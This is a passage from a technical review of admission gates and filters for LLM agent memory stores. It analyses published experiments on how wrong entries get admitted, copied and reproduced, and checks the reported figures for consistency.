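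The seeds need to include some bad entries that score above 81 and some that score below it, and someone other than the scorer has to decide which entries are bad. Riddles would suit this. The experimenters would count the bad entries among the candidates, the admitted answers and the examples that agents retrieved at each stage. Gao and Zhang report only performance, which can rise while bad entries are still getting in. A fifth arm that deletes low-scoring seeds at the start would show what removing them adds. New errors that agents form from later experience would need a different kind of test.

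Each arm also needs many runs. Chen and colleagues describe two runs of the same model, Gemma 3 27B, from equally contaminated stores. In both, seven of the first eight records it read were false. In one run it answered correctly and the store ended up 7% false, while in the other it answered wrongly and the store ended up 99% false. The store never ended mostly false in the first three runs with this model, but it did in 30 of 44 further runs. Runs are cheap, at least with small models and short answers. One batch of 300 cost Chen and colleagues $2.45.

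## An LLM filter compared with a perfect one on three agents

Gao and Zhang never ran INMS without its scorer. In May 2025, Xiong and colleagues compared agents with and without a scorer on tasks with known answers. For each of three agents, they ran the same tasks under four policies for adding entries to the agent's store.

EHRAgent answers questions about hospital patients by writing code that searches a database of health records. AgentDriver plans a car's path for the next three seconds. The CIC-IoT Agent reads traffic statistics, such as packet rates, for internet-connected devices and names the type of attack. Each stored entry pairs a task with the agent's output. The program retrieves four similar entries for each health-records task, one for each driving task and three for each intrusion task. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

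The four policies were:

- **Fixed memory** keeps the starting entries (180 for driving, 100 for each of the others) and adds none.
- **Add everything** stores the output of every finished task.
- **LLM filter** stores an output if a language model judges it good.
- **Oracle filter** stores an output only if it matches the known correct answer.

Xiong and colleagues call the last policy "human evaluation" because they mean it to stand in for a careful reviewer, but a program checks the outputs. A driving plan counts as correct if it is on average less than 2.5 metres from the human driver's path. For the other two agents, the output has to contain the correct answer, so EHRAgent's code could pass by reaching the right number by luck.

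### The instructions behind the LLM filter

The LLM filter gives a yes-or-no verdict, with no points and no threshold, and its instructions differ greatly between the agents.

EHRAgent, which works on health records, judges its own output, with no separate judge. Its prompt instructs it to verify its answer carefully and to reply "TERMINATE" when everything is done. The program treats that reply as a sign that the output is good enough to store.

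For driving, the language model is given the car's state, its surroundings, its target and the planned path. The prompt requires the path to head generally towards the goal, stay in the drivable area and avoid collisions. It also advises leniency, so steady forward movement without a collision may count as success. The oracle filter instead compares the plan with what the human driver did, and its limit is 2.5 metres. A car that travels 5 metres per second slower than the human driver is 15 metres behind after three seconds, so its plan is far outside that limit, even though it may be safe and the language model may accept it.

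The intrusion judge gets the traffic statistics and the agent's answer, and has to reply "correct" or "incorrect". Its prompt contains no criteria or solved examples. To judge soundly, it has to work out which of 34 categories fits the traffic, which is the same task the agent was given.

### Better than storing everything, worse than storing nothing

The table gives the share of tasks each agent solved, with the final number of entries in its store in brackets.

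| Policy | Health records (2,392 tasks) | Driving (2,000 tasks) | Intrusion (1,200 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.89% (100) | 40.53% (180) | 60.25% (100) |
| Add everything | 13.04% (2,411) | 32.48% (2,125) | 60.00% (1,300) |
| LLM filter | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.03% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| Oracle filter | 38.86% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |

All three agents did better with the LLM filter than when every entry was added, but AgentDriver, the driving agent, solved 70 fewer tasks with the filtered store than with only its 180 starting entries. A developer who compared the filter only with an unfiltered store would have seen a gain of about 4.5 points and missed this loss.

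Compared with adding everything, the LLM filter achieved 71% of the oracle filter's gain on health records, 25% on driving and 20% on intrusion. The intrusion figure means little, because the LLM filter's advantage there was eight tasks out of 1,200.

The driving result is the most informative about how well each filter selects entries. The LLM filter added 981 entries and the oracle filter 998, yet their scores differ by 14 points. Store size can't explain that gap, so it must come from which entries each filter added.

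### A lower bound on wrong entries

Xiong and colleagues don't report how many of the LLM filter's entries were wrong, but their figures imply a minimum. The calculation below uses those figures but isn't from the paper.

The health-records agent's store grew from 100 entries to 1,881, so the filter admitted 1,781. The agent solved 31.35% of 2,392 tasks, or about 750. Even if the filter admitted all 750 correct answers, at least 1,031 of the 1,781 admitted entries (58%) were wrong. The same subtraction can be applied to the other two agents.

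| | Health records | Driving | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries the LLM filter added | 1,781 | 981 | 983 |
| Tasks the agent solved | 750 | 741 | 728 |
| Wrong entries among those added | at least 58% | at least 24% | at least 26% |
| False-admission rate | at least 63% | at least 19% | at least 54% |

The true figures are higher if the filter rejected any correct answers, which it almost certainly did. For example, if the driving judge admitted only 60% of the good plans, 55% of the entries it added were wrong.

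Without a filter, 69% of the same health-record answers would have been wrong. EHRAgent's approval step therefore lowered the share of wrong answers among the added entries by at most 11 percentage points.

Oddly, the store with the highest minimum also brought the largest gain over fixed memory. One possible reason is that a wrong answer in health records can still be a useful example. Code that picks the right tables and then miscounts still contains most of what the next run needs. The sign-off may also have kept out the worst runs, those that never produced working code. On driving, the filter was compared with a stronger fixed store, which held paths that human drivers had taken. These explanations are guesses, because the experiment scored only final answers.

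### Experience-following

Xiong and colleagues explain the results with what they call the experience-following property. When a new task closely resembles the task in a retrieved entry, the agent's output tends to closely resemble that entry's output.

Each task has two similarity scores. On health records, the first compares the wording of the new question with that of the retrieved question, using numerical representations of the text. The second comes from a plagiarism detector run on the new code and the retrieved code. With all three agents, as the store grew, the program found closer matches for each new task, and the new outputs became more similar to the retrieved ones.

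The correlation alone doesn't prove copying, because two similar questions about patients call for similar code whether or not the agent has seen the first answer. The driving measure is even weaker evidence. According to the paper's appendix, it compares the predicted path with the correct path instead of the retrieved one, which would make it a measure of accuracy.

AgentDriver had a high success rate with the oracle filter and a far lower one with the less selective policies, even though it had closely matching examples in both cases. A close match therefore seems to help only when the stored output is good.

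### Error propagation, measured against corrected stores

Xiong and colleagues built an error-free variant of each driving run to isolate the effect of wrong entries. The variant retrieves the same examples for each task but replaces the agent's stored path with the correct one, so any difference in performance comes from errors in the stored paths and not from the choice of examples.

Every policy performed worse from the start than its error-free variant, in which the entries were corrected. The gap kept widening when the agent stored everything and when it used the LLM filter. With the oracle filter, the gap narrowed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent slightly outperformed the error-free variant.

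That last result is surprising, since the corrected entries should be at least as good. Ida (2026), in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, slides for a Japanese reading group, suggests that the human driver's path isn't necessarily the best one. Some of the agent's own plans, once filtered, may be easier for it to reuse.

With errors in the stored outputs corrected, agents performed about equally well whether the store kept everything or only what the LLM filter accepted, although the first store was nearly twice as large. The harm from adding everything thus seems to come from wrong outputs, not from clutter that makes good examples harder to find.

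The gap could widen even if the agent made mistakes at a constant rate, because a store that starts with 180 sound entries and grows to 2,125 would still contain a rising share of those mistakes. The scores are better evidence that stored errors lead to more errors, because both agents produced a smaller share of bad candidates with the oracle filter than with fixed memory or when they stored everything. The contamination formula treats that share as fixed. AgentDriver's outputs were wrong 59% of the time with fixed memory, 68% when it stored everything and 49% with the oracle filter. For EHRAgent the figures were 83%, 87% and 61%.

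Copying can also hurt performance when no new entries are added. Xiong and colleagues added random errors to AgentDriver's starting entries and then left the store fixed. Performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks.

### Deletion by later usefulness

A stored entry can be correct and still be a bad example. To catch such entries, Xiong and colleagues delete those with low average usefulness. For driving, their rule removes an entry after at least five retrievals if the average error on those tasks exceeds 5 metres. For health records with the oracle, an entry needs a success rate above 70% to stay.

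Whichever evaluator decided what to admit also decided whether later tasks had succeeded. The gains depended heavily on that choice:

| Evaluator for admission and deletion | Health records | Driving | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | +3.8 points | +0.9 | +4.3 |
| LLM | +0.7 | −3.0 | −7.6 |

Deletion improved the oracle's stores even though every added entry had matched the answer key. On health records, deleted and surviving entries were about equally similar to later questions, but the agent's code for those questions resembled the code in the deleted entries much less than the code in the surviving ones. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay. Possible causes include answers that were right by accident and questions that look alike but need different code.

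With the LLM as evaluator, deletion lowered the intrusion agent's score to 53.08%, well below its score when it stored everything. The final store was also slightly larger than without deletion, at 1,115 entries. By the same subtraction as before, at least 37% of the agent's own entries in that store were wrong. An LLM that labels a failed task a success gives credit to the entries that led to the failure, and one that labels a success a failure can cause good entries to be deleted.

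In the abstract of their July 2026 version, Xiong and colleagues describe evaluations of later tasks as free quality labels for stored entries. The labels are free only if something reliable, such as a test suite, is already evaluating those tasks. They are also less precise when an agent reads several entries at once. EHRAgent reads four, so when a bad entry misleads the agent, a sound entry read with it gets a worse label too.

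Disuse takes less computation to check. Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting entries that the program had retrieved no more than a set number of times (zero or one) over the last 200 or 300 tasks. This shrank the oracle-filtered stores by 60% to 83% and lowered scores by at most 1.5 points. Combining the two rules left EHRAgent with 248 entries instead of 1,012 and a score of 42.88%, the highest in the experiment. However, removing an entry doesn't always remove its error. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how agents can re-create errors when they write new summaries.

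### Other models, as agents and as judges

Xiong and colleagues repeated part of the driving experiment with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 as the agent's model. Both agents showed the same trends as GPT-4o-mini, including experience-following. These runs covered fixed memory and the oracle filter, with and without deletion, but not the LLM filter. They show that a stronger agent still benefits from a clean store, but they didn't test whether a stronger judge would produce one.

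The published version takes up that question with three LLM filters. Two use GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini as they come, and the third uses GPT-4.1-mini after extra training on 300 outputs labelled right or wrong. Ida gives the scores:

| Policy | Health records | Driving | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.75% | 40.11% | 71.50% |
| Add everything | 13.05% | 32.32% | 59.90% |
| GPT-4o-mini filter | 26.19% | 36.92% | 74.00% |
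| GPT-4.1-mini filter | 32.21% | 40.01% | 68.80% |
| Trained GPT-4.1-mini filter | 34.66% | 47.37% | 79.50% |
| Oracle filter | 38.50% | 51.00% | 85.40% |

The trained filter beat fixed memory on driving by more than seven points, so the earlier failure was due to that particular judge. The training examples presumably taught the model what scores well against the answer key, which the lenient driving prompt had not. Ida doubts that 300 labelled examples per task are easy to get, especially where the right answer is hard to define.

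A newer model was not always a better judge, as the untrained GPT-4.1-mini did worse on intrusion than both GPT-4o-mini and fixed memory. Between versions of the paper, the intrusion score rose from 60.25% to 71.50% with fixed memory and from 63.33% to 85.40% with the oracle filter, so the narrow differences in the first version are a poor guide to how much filtering can help this agent.

The published version adds a synthetic agent that predicts the output of a hidden linear function, which let the experimenters set exactly how much error the filter allowed. A prediction counts as correct if it is off by at most 1. The agent succeeded 70.95% of the time when the store admitted only correct predictions, 67.35% when it admitted errors up to 1.2, 65.78% at 1.4 and 63.18% at 1.6. It succeeded 55.48% of the time when everything was stored and 67.53% with a fixed memory, so even a limit of 1.2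 was no better than adding nothing.

More recent judges make fewer mistakes, at least when they have good evidence. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a memory system on coding, terminal and web tasks with models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge has the same information the agent had while it worked, including error messages and public test output. Its verdicts on whether a task was complete, checked against the benchmarks' own results, had a false-positive rate of 9.3% and a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 88.1%. Together these figures imply that it recognised about 85% of the successes. If 69% of candidates were wrong, as with EHRAgent, about 19% of the entries admitted by a gate with those error rates would still be wrong.

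MemGuard also keeps the judge's scores after admission and uses them to rank, merge and archive entries. With Qwen-3.5-Plus on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, agents solved 52.0% of tasks when the judge only filtered new entries and 58.4% with the full system. The full system also stores warnings from failed attempts, so reusing the scores may not account for the whole difference.

How much harm a judge's mistakes do depends on what the entries contain. *ReasoningBank* (2025) describes an agent that stores short lessons from its successes and failures instead of complete outputs. Its judge was right about 72.7% of the shopping tasks in WebArena. When the experimenters simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, the agent's success rate hardly changed, though correct labels gave the best result. A wrong verdict leads the agent to draw a lesson from a failure as though it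 were a success, or the reverse. A lesson such as "check every page of the order history" can still be useful despite that mistake, but a wrong attack label stored as an example to follow can't.

### From one writer to several

Each store in Xiong and colleagues' experiments served a single agent. Experience-following should also occur in a shared store, because a retrieved example affects the model through the text in its prompt, whoever wrote it. The lower bound also holds for a shared store, provided that correct answers are counted across all writers.

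The scores are less transferable to a shared store, because agents with different skills supply different shares of bad candidates, and a weak agent's mistakes can reach a strong agent that wouldn't have made them. But a weak agent could also gain more from a strong agent's entries than from its own. A shared store also grows faster, so agents find close matches sooner, whether good or bad.

If ten agents shared a store that deletes entries by later usefulness, they would reach the minimum of five retrievals sooner than one agent would. A bad entry might therefore be deleted earlier, though up to five different agents could have copied it by then. An entry's average would also combine results from different agents. Code that suits one hospital's database might fail on another's, and the rule could delete it for everyone.

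Xiong and colleagues came closest to testing a varied group when they sorted the health-record and driving tasks into three clusters and presented one cluster after another. Performance generally stayed close to that in the unsorted runs. But all the entries came from one agent with one set of habits, and the three kinds of task arrived in turn instead of competing for space in the same store.

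## Errors that return through later experience

Xiong and colleagues studied error propagation, in which an agent retrieves a faulty entry and copies it. An error can also return after the original entry is gone. Wang and colleagues call this reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (October 2026). It happens when a language model summarises actions that a faulty entry influenced, and so writes the same fault into a new entry.

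The distinction matters for stores that hold both records of what an agent did and saw during a task, often called trajectories, and lessons that a model has inferred from those records. A lesson can be a rule, summary or skill.

### How a bad lesson gets written twice

Wang and colleagues explain their method with invented records from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. In one record, an agent has to heat a mug and put it on a countertop. The game has already listed a microwave in the room, but the agent searches the cabinets and drawers for one and runs out of steps.

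The paper gives no reason for the search. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent was following a stored lesson. The loop could then go like this:

1. The shared store holds the lesson "Search the cabinets and drawers before heating anything."
2. The agent with the mug retrieves the lesson, follows it and fails. This is propagation.
3. Other agents follow the lesson in kitchens with fewer cabinets. They waste some steps but finish in time, and the program saves their records as successes.
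4. A language model reads the successful records and writes a new lesson: "Successful runs begin with a search of the cabinets and drawers." This is reproduction.
5. A developer deletes the original lesson. The new one stays, and so do the records, from which a model could write it a third time.

The model in step 4 doesn't need to see the original lesson, and its summary of the records is accurate. But the records leave out the fact that the agents searched only because they had read a lesson.

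A failed attempt can also pass an error on to later attempts. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) gives the example of a task that forbids paying for a reservation change with travel certificates. An agent tries to pay that way, and the system rejects the payment. The agent concludes that its steps were in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and retry, so the next agent attempts the same forbidden payment. *Honest Lying* (2026) reports that agents reuse such mistaken diagnoses across attempts, even when the task contradicts them.

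### Where a gate can break the loop

Wang and colleagues divide one turn of the loop into three probabilities:

- *q* is the chance that the records a model summarises include at least one from an agent that had a bad lesson in its prompt.
- *α* is the chance that the new lesson is then bad as well.
- *η* is the chance that the program admits this bad lesson to the store.

The chance that all three happen is *qαη*. With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, 6% of attempts to write a lesson would put an inherited error in the store. The total share of bad lessons could be higher, because models also write bad lessons from clean records.

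A gate directly affects *η*, which is the false-admission rate for bad candidates with a bad ancestor. If the gate rejected every bad lesson, *η* would be zero and no lesson could carry the error into the store again. *η* could be much higher than the ordinary false-admission rate if inherited errors are harder to recognise. If *η* were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the 6% in the example would become 12%.

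### Keeping the records and discarding the lessons

Wang and colleagues tested agents on ALFWorld, on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and on ScienceWorld (school science experiments in text form). The agents ran on three open models: Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B. In each of ten rounds, an agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. They repeated the whole experiment three times.

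The table gives average success after the last round across the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The plain agent's figure is an average of the paper's nine results.

| What the agent keeps between tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain agent) | 40.6% |
| Records | 53.5% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Records, plus temporary guidance for each task | 59.9% |

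The paper's title slightly overstates these results. Agents that kept lessons did better than the plain agent in all nine combinations, but adding lessons to records lowered success in seven of the nine. In the worst case, Llama on ScienceWorld, success fell from 20.0% to 7.2%.

The last row shows Anti-Persistence, the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose. The program stores records and outcomes but no lessons. For each new task, it either shows the agent some similar records or has a model write guidance from them, and it discards the guidance when the task ends. The guidance can describe useful patterns of action, lay out a plan, or list mistakes to avoid.

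To choose among these four options, the program looks up the results of up to ten similar tasks. An option's score is its average past reward plus a bonus for options it has seldom tried:

score = average reward + 0.5 × √(ln *N* / *n*)

*N* is the number of tasks looked up, and *n* is how many of them used the option. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus a small penalty if a model had to write guidance. In the paper's worked example, an agent has to heat an egg. Listing mistakes was the option used in two of the ten tasks, with an average reward of 0.65. Its score of 1.19 is the highest, ahead of the runner-up's 0.84, so a model reads three failures, including the one with the mug, and one success. It then writes three rules, including one to go straight to the microwave.

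Another comparison changed only whether the program stored the guidance afterwards or discarded it. Discarding it was better in all four combinations tested. With Llama on ALFWorld, agents solved 54.7% of tasks when the program discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it stored it. The plain agent did slightly better than the latter, at 29.3%. With Qwen on the same tasks, the advantage of discarding the guidance was only 3.3 points.

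These results show that stored lessons can be harmful, but not that reproduction is the cause. An old lesson could do the same harm because it was reused directly or because it was written for a different task. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Anti-Persistence does not completely prevent errors from returning. The records still show what agents did under earlier guidance, and a model can learn the same bad habit from them.

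### Evidence that errors pass from lesson to lesson

Wang and colleagues looked more directly for errors that reproduce by tracing lessons back to the earlier lessons they came from. They flagged a lesson if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than agents that didn't. In most of the six combinations they examined, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for Llama on ALFWorld.

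Difficult tasks could produce the same pattern. Agents mostly retrieve lessons about a hard type of task when they face that task, so both the old lesson and its descendant would look harmful even if both were sound. The paper also doesn't report how many lessons were in each group. The audit is consistent with reproduction but weak evidence for it.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for a shorter version of the loop. GPT-5.4 wrote lessons from a stream of grid puzzles and was then tested on the puzzles with those lessons. It solved 50.0% of the test puzzles if it could see its old lessons while adding new ones, and 70.0% if the old lessons were hidden during writing. It could not edit existing lessons in either case, so the difference comes from the influence of old lessons on new ones. With the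 original records and no lessons, it solved 76.6%.

This influence passes from old lessons to new ones through the prompt of the model that writes them, without an agent having to act on the old lessons first. It therefore supports only part of Wang and colleagues' account. It also suggests an easy precaution, leaving old lessons out of that prompt.

Correct records don't guarantee correct lessons. Zhang, Lin and colleagues took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without a memory and gave it the right solution to each one as it updated its lessons. After ten rounds it could solve only 10 of the 19. When it instead summarised all the solutions in a single update, it still solved all 19, even after many refreshes. Even a perfect filter on the solutions would have admitted them all, since they were correct and the errors arose only when the model turned them into lessons. A filter therefore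 has to check the lesson as well as the record behind it.

In the same paper's WebShop experiments, one stored workflow led agents to keep clicking "Next" through the search results when they should have bought something. Removing that workflow raised the success rate.

### A small gate in the first study

Wang and colleagues included an admission gate in a side experiment on WebShop, with Qwen as the agent's model. GPT-5.5 assessed each new skill before the program stored it. With this gate, the success rate for agents that kept only lessons rose from 38.7% to 46.0%.

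The experimenters then gave the approved skills, as a fixed extra layer of memory, to agents using Anti-Persistence. These agents already got guidance written for the task at hand. Adding the skills lowered the agents' success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%, even though a much stronger model had inspected and approved the skills. Some of the skills may have been wrong, but sound general advice could also have distracted the agents from the more specific guidance.

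The paper doesn't report a false-admission rate for this gate or trace the descendants of the skills it admitted. The 7.3-point gain shows that the gate improved the collection of lessons, but it could have done so by removing vague or useless skills while still admitting inherited errors.

Another side experiment suggests how much it matters whether an admitted skill is correct. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills for 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps, with a correct rule in one skill and a wrong rule in the other. Qwen solved 40% of the tasks with the correct skills, 20% with the wrong ones and 23% with none. The last two figures differ by about one task, so the harm from a wrong skill here was mainly the loss of the help a correct one would have given.

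### Errors that disappear from replies but stay in memory

Wang and colleagues observed whole stores over many tasks. In *When Errors Become Memories* (2026), Xiao, Wang and colleagues followed single errors through conversations between an assistant and a simulated user. They built 144 conversations of 15 turns and inserted one false statement into the assistant's third reply in each. The statements were about things such as the user's preferences, plans and routines.

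An error can persist in such a conversation if the program writes it to the assistant's memory or if the user builds the next question on it. To separate these two routes, Xiao and colleagues ran each conversation in four versions, with the error entering through memory only, the next question only, both, or neither. They measured the error's total effect as the difference between the error rates in the "both" and "neither" versions.

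The effect on ordinary replies faded quickly. One turn after the error, the share of replies containing the false statement was 58 percentage points higher for the model Qwen2.5-7B and 64 points higher for OLMo3-7B. After twelve turns, the increases were 4 and 7 points.

Xiao and colleagues inspected the assistant's memory and asked it directly about the false statement. Traces of the statement generally lasted longer in memory than in the assistant's replies. Some errors had disappeared from the replies but were still in memory or came back when the assistant was asked about them. For example, if an assistant wrongly records that a user prefers morning flights, the error won't show in a conversation about restaurants, but it will matter the next time the user books a flight.

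Good recent output is poor evidence that a store is free of errors. Evaluating a filter requires inspecting the entries or asking questions that would expose stored errors. Recent output could be even weaker evidence for a shared store, because the agents active this week may not work on the tasks that a bad entry affects.

How long an error survived also depended on how the memory worked. When the memory was a running summary, rewritten after every turn, errors gradually dropped out. When it stored each exchange as a separate entry and retrieved the three most relevant, errors stayed in memory at a high rate throughout. Rewriting helped here because it loses information, including false information. It made memory worse in the puzzle experiments because it also loses information that is true.

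In a final test, Xiao and colleagues tried to repair the damage three turns after the error. Restoring only the conversation reduced the remaining effect by 27.5%, restoring only the memory by 70.2%, and restoring both by 98.3%. Restoring only the memory left nearly a third of the effect because the error was still in the conversation, where the assistant could read it again. Deleting a bad lesson from a shared store is similarly incomplete if records from agents that followed the lesson remain.

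This study had no admission gate. Xiao and colleagues also excluded any conversation in which the false statement did not reach the memory, so their results describe only what happens after an error has been admitted. Each memory served one user in one conversation, so the experiments did not measure how fast an error would spread between agents.

### Why a different judge can need a different threshold

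A language model, Qwen2.5-32B, judged whether each reply or memory contained the false statement. Xiao and colleagues had a second model, GLM-5.2, repeat all 35,280 judgments. The two models agreed 91.9% of the time, but GLM-5.2 found fewer errors overall.

The main conclusions held under the second judge. Xiao and colleagues had calculated 72 total effects, one for each combination of model, type of evidence and distance from the error, and all 72 kept the same direction. Each effect is the difference in error rate between two versions of a conversation, so much of a judge's general leniency cancels out.

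A gate with a fixed threshold compares a single score with a fixed number, so a scorer's leniency doesn't cancel out as it would in a comparison between two candidates. Suppose one scorer gives a sound candidate 88 and a flawed one 80, and a more lenient scorer gives them 94 and 86. Both scorers put the sound candidate eight points ahead, but at the INMS threshold of 81, the gate rejects the flawed candidate with the first scorer and admits it with the second.

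The judges in this study gave yes-or-no verdicts, so the comparison with scores is an analogy, but a yes-or-no gate has the same problem. A gate that used GLM-5.2 instead of Qwen2.5-32B as its judge would reject fewer candidates for this kind of error. On a sample of 900 judgments, GPT-5.5 agreed with GLM-5.2 96.1% of the time and with Qwen2.5-32B 89.3% of the time, which suggests that Qwen2.5-32B, the original judge, flagged some errors that weren't there. Developers who change the scorer should therefore reset the threshold using candidates already known to be good or bad.

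### What a scorer can miss in a single candidate

Neither study tested whether a gate can stop inherited errors, so any implications for gates are inferred. The main one is that a candidate can look sound on its own and still contain an error inherited from an earlier entry.

A careful scorer using the hypothetical rubric for the version-number entry might give the second cabinet lesson 91 points, well above the threshold of 75. The lesson is clear, it applies to many chores, and every record it cites does begin with a search. Giving the scorer access to the evidence doesn't help here, because the original lesson shaped that evidence.

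More evidence of the same kind could make the problem worse. If five agents follow the lesson to search first and succeed, the scorer receives five records that support it, even though all five agents had read the same advice.

A gate could detect this only if it had a record of which lessons were in each agent's prompt. Wang and colleagues saved that information for their audit, and a program could save it routinely. The scorer could then compare agents that had read the cabinet lesson with agents that hadn't. If those that hadn't read it went straight to the microwave and finished in fewer steps, that would be grounds for rejecting the new lesson.

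Showing agents where a record came from is unlikely to be enough. Chen and colleagues marked the source of each record in their self-written store, but the marks did not reliably reduce the number of stores that ended up mostly false. An agent's own answers were right about as often as the records it had read, so knowing which answers were its own did little to help the model judge whether they were true.

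Once a store has been in use for a while, nearly all agents may have read a popular lesson. A developer could keep a comparison group by running a small share of tasks without any lessons. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, agents that kept only lessons had a success rate about 8 percentage points higher than the plain agent. With that difference, withholding lessons on 5% of tasks would lower overall success by about 0.4 points.

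Ancestry would also help after a bad lesson has been found, since the program could locate every entry that descends from it. The program shouldn't delete all of these entries automatically, because many of them could be good. The saved list shows which lessons were in an agent's prompt, not which ones the agent followed.

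## Moving the threshold: usefulness scores in A-MAC

Gao and Zhang based the INMS threshold on average scores. A-MAC, which Zhang and colleagues at the software company Workday published in March 2026, learns its threshold from candidates already labelled good or bad. The team also reports A-MAC's performance at seven thresholds, so readers can see what a stricter gate removes.

A-MAC was built for an assistant that talks with a user over many sessions. Each candidate is one piece of information from the conversation. Since "good" here means worth keeping, a bad candidate is often true but useless. The experiments don't involve several agents writing to one store, though the gate doesn't depend on who wrote a candidate.

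### Five signals and their weights

The gate gives each candidate five scores between 0 and 1.

- **Utility** is a language model's estimate of how useful the candidate will be later.
- **Confidence** is the candidate's best ROUGE-L match with an earlier turn of the conversation, a measure of shared wording.
- **Novelty** is one minus the candidate's similarity to the closest entry in the store.
- **Recency** starts at 1 and halves about every 69 hours after the information comes up.
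- **Content type** comes from rules that look for patterns of words. Preferences and statements of identity score high, and passing states such as moods score low.

The total is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

*S* = *w*₁ × utility + *w*₂ × confidence + *w*₃ × novelty + *w*₄ × recency + *w*₅ × content type

To set the weights and threshold, Zhang and colleagues tried many combinations on labelled conversations and kept the one with the highest average F1 in five rounds of validation. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

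F1 = 2 × good candidates admitted / (all candidates admitted + all good candidates)

The A-MAC paper doesn't list the winning weights. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that retests the gate, gives them as 0.6 for content type and 0.1 for each of the other four signals, with a threshold of 0.55.

With these weights, content type decides many cases almost by itself. In an invented example, the candidate "Maya prefers window seats" might score 0.8 for utility, 0.7 for confidence, 0.9 for novelty, 1 for recency and 0.9 for content type, for a total of 0.88. "Maya is tired today" might score 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 0.2 on the same measures, for a total of 0.42. The gate admits the first and rejects the second. With equal weights, the second would score 0.64 and pass.

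The maximum score for content type adds 0.6 to a candidate's total, which is enough to admit it even if the language model gives it the lowest score for usefulness and nothing in the conversation supports it. If a candidate scores below 0.25 for content type, it fails even with the maximum score for everything else.

The confidence signal does little to stop false statements, so scoring for correctness requires a different kind of check. For example, "Alice graduated in 2015" gives the wrong year, but three of its four words match the true sentence. Confidence therefore falls from 1 to 0.75, which lowers the total score by only 0.025.

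The novelty score can also count against corrections. A-MAC looks for a conflict when a candidate's similarity to a stored entry is above 0.85 but the content differs, so a correction gets less than 0.15 for novelty. The entry it corrects may have scored close to 1 when it was new. If the other signals are equal and the program compares the two original totals, the correction scores almost 0.09 lower. Zhang and colleagues write that A-MAC then keeps the higher-scoring version, which would be the outdated one. But in their pseudocode, the lower-scoring candidate is added to the store as a separate entry, so the agent can find both versions.

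### A lead of about 0.04 over the next system

Zhang and colleagues used about 1,500 labelled candidates from 30 conversations and held out 225 for testing. They compared A-MAC with the admission rules of three other memory systems. MemGPT's rule combines recency with importance as judged by a language model, and MemoryBank's rule adds relevance to these. A-mem has a language model write structured notes about each candidate. They also compared A-MAC with random admission and with a version that weights A-MAC's own signals equally.

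| Gate | Precision | Recall | F1 | Time per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.278 | under 1 ms |
| MemGPT | 0.316 | 0.333 | 0.324 | 2,765 ms |
| MemoryBank | 0.368 | 0.583 | 0.452 | 2,843 ms |
| Equal weights | 0.362 | 0.694 | 0.476 | 2,916 ms |
| A-mem | 0.371 | 1.000 | 0.541 | 3,831 ms |
| A-MAC | 0.417 | 0.972 | 0.583 | 2,644 ms |

Every recall in the table is a multiple of 1/36, which suggests there were 36 good candidates or a multiple of 36. For every 36 good candidates, A-mem admitted all 36 along with 61 bad ones, while A-MAC admitted 35 good and 49 bad. A-MAC thus admitted 12 fewer bad entries but missed one good one, and most of the entries it admitted were still bad.

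The comparison doesn't include a gate that admits everything. In the data Zhang and colleagues used to study the threshold, such a gate has an F1 of 0.529. If the test data had a similar mix, admitting everything would beat every method in the table except A-mem and A-MAC, and A-MAC would improve F1 by about 0.05 over having no gate.

Zhang and colleagues call their benchmark LoCoMo, the name of a known collection of long conversations with questions about them. The A-MAC paper describes 30 conversations of 15 to 40 turns each, but Zhang and Li, who also used LoCoMo, describe 10 conversations of 400 to 700 turns. The A-MAC paper doesn't explain the difference, so its scores shouldn't be compared with other results on LoCoMo.

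The second problem is that the reported F1 scores are inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.482 on the 127 test candidates from personal conversations, 0.338 on the 98 from professional ones, and 0.583 on all 225. The F1 for a combined set always lies between the scores of its parts, so at least one of these figures must come from different data or a different setup. This makes it hard to assess the claim that the same weights work in both domains, especially as both domain scores are below the 0.541 reported for A-mem.

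### Most of the time for little of the benefit

Zhang and colleagues also removed one signal at a time and measured how long each one takes to compute.

| Signal | Time per candidate | F1 without the signal | Loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content type | 14 ms | 0.476 | 0.107 |
| Novelty | 32 ms | 0.555 | 0.028 |
| Utility (language model) | 2,580 ms | 0.560 | 0.023 |
| Confidence | 18 ms | 0.568 | 0.015 |
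| Recency | under 1 ms | 0.570 | 0.013 |

The language model takes 97.6% of the time, yet removing it lowers F1 by only 0.023. A gate using only the other four signals would take about 64 milliseconds per candidate, roughly a fortieth as long, and would still have a higher F1 than A-mem. The drop is also small in absolute terms. With 36 good candidates, admitting five more bad ones would cause it.

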